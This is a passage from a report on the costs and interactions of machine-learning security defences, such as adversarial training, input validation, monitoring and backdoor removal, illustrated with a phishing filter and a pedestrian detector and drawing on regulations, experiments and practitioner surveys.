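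CERRE also describes a hospital in which one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery and passes its score to others, including one that warns of complications afterwards. An update to the risk model could follow its approved plan and still shift the scores enough that the warning system works less well. The email provider could have the same problem if a retrained filter gave lower scores overall and a later detector still used the old threshold. Everything that uses a model's output therefore still needs to be tested, even when the model has an approved update plan.

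Companies have some time to prepare. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Under the new dates given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates can benefit from a grace period. In the original Act, a significant change in a system's design ended that protection, so a company planning a major redesign should check whether it will happen before or after the relevant date.

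In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices agree changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Congress put these plans into law in December 2022. Under the FDA's guidance, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan as part of the device's review, the maker can release changes that follow it without a new application. The plans can cover both manual updates by engineers and automatic learning, whereas the exception in the EU Act refers to systems that continue to learn.

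Advance plans suit regular retraining better than emergencies, because nobody can describe a future attack in detail. A company can still plan the form of its response, for example by getting advance approval to retrain on confirmed attacks if the new model passes a fixed set of tests. If an attack requires a response outside the plan, blocking the attacker's accounts or returning to a previously assessed version usually raises fewer legal questions than releasing a new model.

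## What each stage costs and how defences affect one another

Besides taking work to build, a defence can slow the phishing filter down, make it less accurate on ordinary mail or weaken another defence. Researchers have measured some of these effects, though mostly on image models.

### Accuracy on ordinary images

*SecMLOps*, the framework with the 80 per cent robustness rule, tested its pedestrian detector on CityPersons, a collection of street photographs from 27 cities with 2,975 training images and 500 test images. A detector misses fewer pedestrians when it is allowed more false alarms, so the researchers averaged the miss rate over nine false-alarm rates, from one per hundred images to one per image.

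The study combined four techniques, all applied before release. CutMix pastes patches of one training image into another, so that the model depends less on any single image and its label. Early stopping ends training when results on a separate set of images stop improving. Adversarial training uses projected gradient descent, as in the handwritten-digit experiment. Distillation trains one model to imitate another.

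The table gives miss rates for pedestrians who are mostly visible and at least 50 pixels tall. The poisoning attack moved each pedestrian's label to another object, such as a tree or a streetlight, with a probability of 10 per cent.

| Attack | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoned labels | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
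| Poisoned labels and fast gradient sign method | 46.2% | 17.6% |
| Poisoned labels and DeepFool | 52.5% | 18.6% |
| Fast gradient sign method and DeepFool | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defended detector did far better under every attack, but it missed about 1.5 more pedestrians per hundred on ordinary images. Under the fast gradient sign method, it missed 20.7 fewer per hundred. If attackers use that method on a share *a* of all images, the defences reduce total misses only when 20.7 × *a* is greater than 1.5 × (1 − *a*), so *a* must be above 6.8 per cent. Few car makers would expect attackers to alter one street image in 15. But the calculation counts every miss equally, and an attacker would choose the moment when a miss does the most harm.

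The 1.5 points may also be too low. In a second experiment, the team counted the epochs (passes through the training images) the detector needed before its miss rate settled. Without defences, the miss rate settled at 11.3 per cent after 290 epochs. With adversarial training at a strength of 0.02, it settled at 16.35 per cent after 320 epochs, and at a strength of 0.04, it settled at 23.65 per cent after 450 epochs.

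These figures don't match the table. The 11.3 per cent equals the undefended result for small pedestrians in the main experiment, so the second experiment may have used that group. Even if it did, the defended results differ, because the detector missed 14.0 per cent of small pedestrians in the main experiment and 16.35 per cent in the second. The two experiments used different early-stopping settings, which could explain some of the gap. The defence could plausibly raise the miss rate on ordinary images by 1.5 to 5 points, and with the stronger training the increase was about 12 points.

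Some of the differences may be due to chance. The undefended detector missed 42.8 per cent of small pedestrians under the fast gradient sign method alone, but 38.9 per cent when the labels were poisoned as well. Poisoning the labels shouldn't help the detector, so differences of a few points in these results deserve little weight.

### Training time and running time

The epoch counts understate the extra computing because they leave out the search for damaging changes to each image. If the search takes ten steps, each batch needs 11 gradient passes instead of one, and 320 epochs take about 12 times as much computing as the 290 epochs of undefended training. For 450 epochs the ratio is about 17, and for the handwritten-digit classifier it was 42.

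The defended detector was also slower, averaging 47 milliseconds per image on an NVIDIA A100, a processor designed for machine learning, compared with 39 for the undefended one. *SecMLOps* attributes the difference to adversarial training. That is unlikely if both detectors have the same structure, because training changes the values of the weights but not the number of multiplications. The paper also reports that input validation, which looks for corrupted or malicious images, adds 5 to 8 milliseconds, so validation alone could account for the whole difference. If the 47 milliseconds don't include validation, the total is 52 to 55, and the defences add 33 to 41 per cent to the time per image instead of 21.

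A processor that handles one image at a time can keep up with a camera taking 25 images a second if each image takes 39 milliseconds. At 47 milliseconds it can process only 21 a second, so the car would need more hardware or would have to skip images. The same delay matters much less for email. If the phishing filter needed 8 more milliseconds per message, no user would notice, and a million messages a day would take 2.2 more hours of processor time.

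*SecMLOps* suggests recovering the lost time through quantisation, which speeds up the arithmetic by storing the weights with fewer digits. The quantised detector had an overhead of only 8 per cent and kept 94 per cent of its robustness. But quantisation would also speed up an undefended detector, so the 8 per cent probably understates how much the defences slow the detector. The paper also suggests validating images less often on motorways than in cities, but an attacker who knew this would choose a motorway.

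Monitoring took another 2.3 gigabytes of memory and 12 to 15 per cent more processor cycles. Its benefit is unknown, because the attack experiments tested only the four training techniques. The paper attributes the results partly to continuous monitoring, but no experiment compared the detector with and without it. The benefit of input validation is also unknown, because the paper classes CutMix and early stopping as input validation, and neither examines live images. Most of the running overhead probably came from parts of the system that no attack experiment tested.

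The researchers also compared the full set with some of its parts. With 15 per cent of labels poisoned, the full set had a miss rate of about 22 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for adversarial training with early stopping, 35 per cent for CutMix and 40 per cent for distillation. When the researchers combined all three attacks at their strongest, the full set missed about 40 per cent and adversarial training with early stopping missed over 55 per cent. In some other tests, however, this pair matched or beat the full set. A team with little time should probably start with these two techniques. The researchers didn't remove single techniques from the full set, so it is unclear whether the detector needs both CutMix and distillation.

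### Eleven defences in one pipeline

One team chose the pedestrian detector's four techniques to work together, but most organisations would have to combine tools from different research groups. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues at Purdue University (2026) tested how well such tools work together, starting with 35 published techniques. Some defend against evasion or poisoning, while others protect privacy, reduce bias, explain a model's decisions or help prove who owns it.

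Eleven of the 35 techniques had no public code. The team also dropped four designed for tables of data instead of images and six with faults it couldn't repair. The remaining 14 ran and gave consistent results, and the team included 11 of them in a common pipeline. The email provider should therefore expect to reject about two published defences for every one it can use.

Even the usable tools needed some work. One outlier detector produced only a list of ones and zeros, so the team had to add a step that deleted the flagged images before the next tool could run.

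The team then applied the tools in over 700 combinations to ResNet-20, a small image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. It compared combinations that differed by a single tool. The team called a change of 2 to 5 per cent in a measure such as accuracy under attack "moderate" and a larger change "severe". The paper mostly reports these labels instead of exact figures.

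### Which defences conflict

The watermark is a small pattern that the owner adds to some training images along with a chosen label, so a stolen copy of the model reacts to the pattern. Fingerprinting looks for signs of theft without planting anything in the model. Differentially private training adds noise so the model reveals little about any single training example. The autoencoder is a separate network that processes each image before the classifier receives it.

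The table shows some of the pairs. A conflict means that at least one measure became more than 2 per cent worse.

| Pair of defences | Result |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training and backdoor removal after training | Conflict |
| Adversarial training and watermark | Conflict |
| Adversarial training and fingerprinting | Conflict |
| Watermark and backdoor removal after training | Conflict |
| Differentially private training and autoencoder | Conflict |
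| Adversarial training and outlier removal before training | Both improve by over 5% |
| Adversarial training and autoencoder | Accuracy under attack improves by over 5% |
| Autoencoder and fingerprinting | No change |
| Watermark and outlier removal before training | No change |

Sharma and colleagues checked 15 pairs of defences that earlier researchers had studied, and found conflicts in eight. Five of the 15 pairs included adversarial training, and all five conflicted. Adversarial training did better in previously untested pairs, such as the one with outlier removal. The stage at which a defence is applied matters as well as its purpose. Cleaning the data before adversarial training helped both defences, but trying to remove a backdoor from the finished model caused a conflict.

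This watermark conflicts with backdoor removal because it is itself a backdoor. The owner plants it on purpose, using the same method as an attacker, so the removal tool can't distinguish it from an attacker's backdoor. A provider that wants both protections should probably use a different kind of ownership check, such as fingerprinting, which didn't conflict with backdoor removal.

Of the defences tested, the autoencoder is the closest to a separate detector around the model. Adversarial training interfered with fingerprinting, but the autoencoder did not. This gives some support for using separate components, since a tool that doesn't change the model's weights has fewer ways to disturb other defences. However, the autoencoder did conflict with differentially private training.

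Order can matter within a single stage too. When the team used only the watermark and outlier removal, the order of the two made no difference. Once it added adversarial training, removing outliers first made the watermark over 5 per cent easier to detect. If the watermark comes first, the outlier tool may remove some marked images because they look unusual. The email provider could have a similar problem if it added disguised phishing messages to its training data and then ran a filter for odd-looking mail. It should clean the users' data before adding its own attack examples.

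### Why testing pairs isn't enough

Adding the autoencoder to adversarial training made the classifier more accurate under attack, but adding it to a set of defences that also included the watermark, outlier removal and backdoor removal lowered that accuracy. A provider that had tested the autoencoder only with adversarial training would have expected it to improve the larger set too.

Predicting conflicts without experiments is also unreliable. Sharma and colleagues describe an earlier method that predicts conflicts from how each tool works. It predicted that adversarial training and backdoor removal would be compatible, but its developers found in experiments that they weren't. Results also differ between tools of the same kind. Two earlier papers reported that adversarial training and fingerprinting work together, but a third, which used other versions of both, found a conflict.

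*Landseer* accepted differences of up to 3 per cent as normal variation when reproducing published results but counted a change of 2 per cent as interference, so some of the moderate effects may be noise. Two of the severe effects are also hard to believe. Adding fingerprinting or a tool for explaining decisions to the set of five raised accuracy under attack by over 5 per cent, although both tools normally only inspect a model and shouldn't make it more robust.

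The paper reports that tools used before or during training interfered with others in over 95 per cent of combinations. But the team counted improvements as interference, so this doesn't mean that 95 per cent of combinations did harm. Some conflicts may also have come from incompatible settings, because the team kept each tool's original training settings. The team tested only one small classifier on one dataset, so the email provider can't assume that the same pairs would conflict in a mail filter. The more general finding, that defences can affect each other in ways nobody predicted, is much more likely to apply there.

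Because defences can affect one another, adding them one at a time and testing only the newest is risky. The provider should rerun the tests for every existing defence after each addition. With six defences, it could also train one filter with all six and six more that each leave out a different one. If leaving out a defence changes nothing, the provider may be able to drop it.

That takes seven training runs instead of the 64 needed to test every combination, but it can still be slow. If an ordinary run takes an hour and adversarial training takes 42 times as long, the seven runs would take 253 hours, or ten and a half days on one machine. The provider releases a new filter every week, so it would have to use several machines or run the full comparison only when it adds a defence. The provider might also wrongly drop two defences that stop the same attacks, because leaving out either one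 alone changes nothing.

### What teams do and what stops them

Many teams are so small that they would struggle to fill the eight roles in *SecMLOps*. In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 people in 11 countries who work with machine learning, and two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer. Seventy per cent of respondents had met problems in live systems, commonly including falling accuracy, slow responses and security violations.

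Most respondents preferred automated monitoring, but many still monitored by hand because the automated tools were too complex or didn't suit their systems. Respondents had trouble connecting the tools to their models and setting alert thresholds, and they reported extra work, strained computing resources and alert fatigue. Naveed and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners in which most models in use had no monitoring. A team without monitoring can still retrain on a schedule, but it will probably learn of an attack only from its users.

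The survey covers monitoring in general, and few of the respondents' projects aimed to stop criminals. Risk management and fraud detection made up 10 per cent of their reasons for using machine learning, and security and compliance made up 1 per cent. An email provider that deals with phishing every day is probably better prepared than most of the respondents.

Lack of knowledge is another obstacle. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a cybersecurity conference. Those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, but a background in machine learning made no clear difference. With so few people and six comparisons, this could be chance, but larger studies the paper cites also suggest a lack of knowledge. One, covering 28 organisations,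 found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. Another, with 72 participants, found low awareness of the threats and more attention to making models work than to securing them.

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) attributes this partly to universities, which teach future practitioners little about the subject. The paper adds that people who don't distinguish attacks on models from ordinary IT attacks may overestimate their existing defences. For example, someone at the email provider might think that a firewall and strong passwords protect against poisoned labels.

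People can also misjudge how safe their tools are. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) examined popular software and websites for sharing models, and surveyed practitioners to learn how the tools' security claims influence users. It found previously unknown vulnerabilities and a mismatch between perceived and actual security.

Even a well-informed team may neglect security if nobody is responsible for it. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review that covers controls for matters such as fairness and privacy, finds that teams often treat these controls as optional. It also finds that organisations may lack clear ownership, incentives or management support for work with no immediate functional benefit. Security probably has the same problem, since a check that stops an attack adds nothing users can see.

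### Costs by stage

The table lists costs for the nine stages, with some stages combined. "Measured" means somebody recorded the figure in an experiment or a working system, and "calculated" means it follows from other figures or from how the defence works. "Unknown" means there is no good figure. The calculated staff hours are for the phishing filter.

| Stage and defence | One-off building work | Cost per request | Cost per update | Staff time |
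|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and design: threat analysis | Unknown | None (calculated) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Data engineering: label checks | Unknown | None (calculated) | One extra training run for each batch tested (calculated) | 333 hours to read a day's labels (calculated) |
| Experimentation and pipeline testing: retesting six defences | Unknown | None (calculated) | Seven training runs (calculated) | Unknown |
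| Integration and delivery: signing and staged rollout | Unknown | None (calculated) | Eight more phishing messages delivered in a half-hour rollout (calculated) | Unknown |
| Continuous training: adversarial training | Unknown | None (calculated) | 10% to 55% more epochs for the pedestrian detector (measured); 42 times the gradient passes for the digit classifier (calculated) | Unknown |
| Serving: input validation and detectors | About 1,700 hours of test attacks on Anthropic's 2026 system (measured); engineering time unknown | 5 to 8 ms per image for the pedestrian detector (measured); under 1% of the model's computing at Anthropic (calculated) | 16 to 24 hours at Sangfor (measured) | Two hours per new threat at Sangfor (measured) |
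| Monitoring: drift tests and alerts | Unknown | 12% to 15% more processor cycles and 2.3 GB of memory in total for the pedestrian detector (measured) | Unknown | 65 hours a day to review alerts (calculated) |

For the email provider, staff time is likely to be a bigger problem than computing. The extra 8 milliseconds per message add up to 2.2 processor hours a day, while reviewing alerts takes 65 staff hours a day. At two hours per threat, preparing detectors for Sangfor's 15 threats in two months would have taken about 30 staff hours, less than half of what the email provider spends on alert review in one day. Reducing alert review would therefore save more staff time than speeding up detector updates.

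The defences need different resources for each update. Adversarial training mainly needs computing power, which the provider can rent as needed. Checking labels and responding to alerts require trained analysts, who are much harder to find during an attack.

### Measurements that are still missing

The largest gap in the cost data is the work of building the defences. The figure for Anthropic covers only the hours that people spent attacking the finished system. *Landseer* reports which tools its team could get working and what the team had to change, but not the engineer-hours needed to set up and maintain each tool, which a company needs to plan a budget. The email provider could collect this information fairly easily by having engineers record their hours separately for each defence.

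Epochs and gradient passes allow rough comparisons of training effort, but the provider also needs to know how many hours a complete update takes on its own machines, including failed runs and repeated tests. For monitoring and input validation, it needs to compare the attacks stopped with the time, memory and staff hours used, all measured on the same system. It could do this by running the same attacks with each component switched on and off.

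Little is also known about how detectors and retraining affect each other over many updates. Sharma and colleagues tested defences on a classifier that was never retrained on new attacks. In a live system, each retraining can shift the scores that a detector's threshold depends on, and the filter may learn to catch messages that the detector already stops.

The provider could test this with four groups of test mailboxes: one with neither a new detector nor a newly retrained filter, one with only the detector, one with only the retrained filter, and one with both. Suppose 100 of 1,000 phishing messages get through with neither, 40 with only the detector and 50 with only the retrained filter. If the two defences make unrelated mistakes, about 20 should get through with both, because 100 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20. If 35 get through, the defences largely stop the same messages, and retraining adds little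 to the detector. If 45 get through, one is weakening the other, because the detector alone let through only 40. The provider should repeat the test over several months of weekly releases, with attackers who can adapt to each group's defences.
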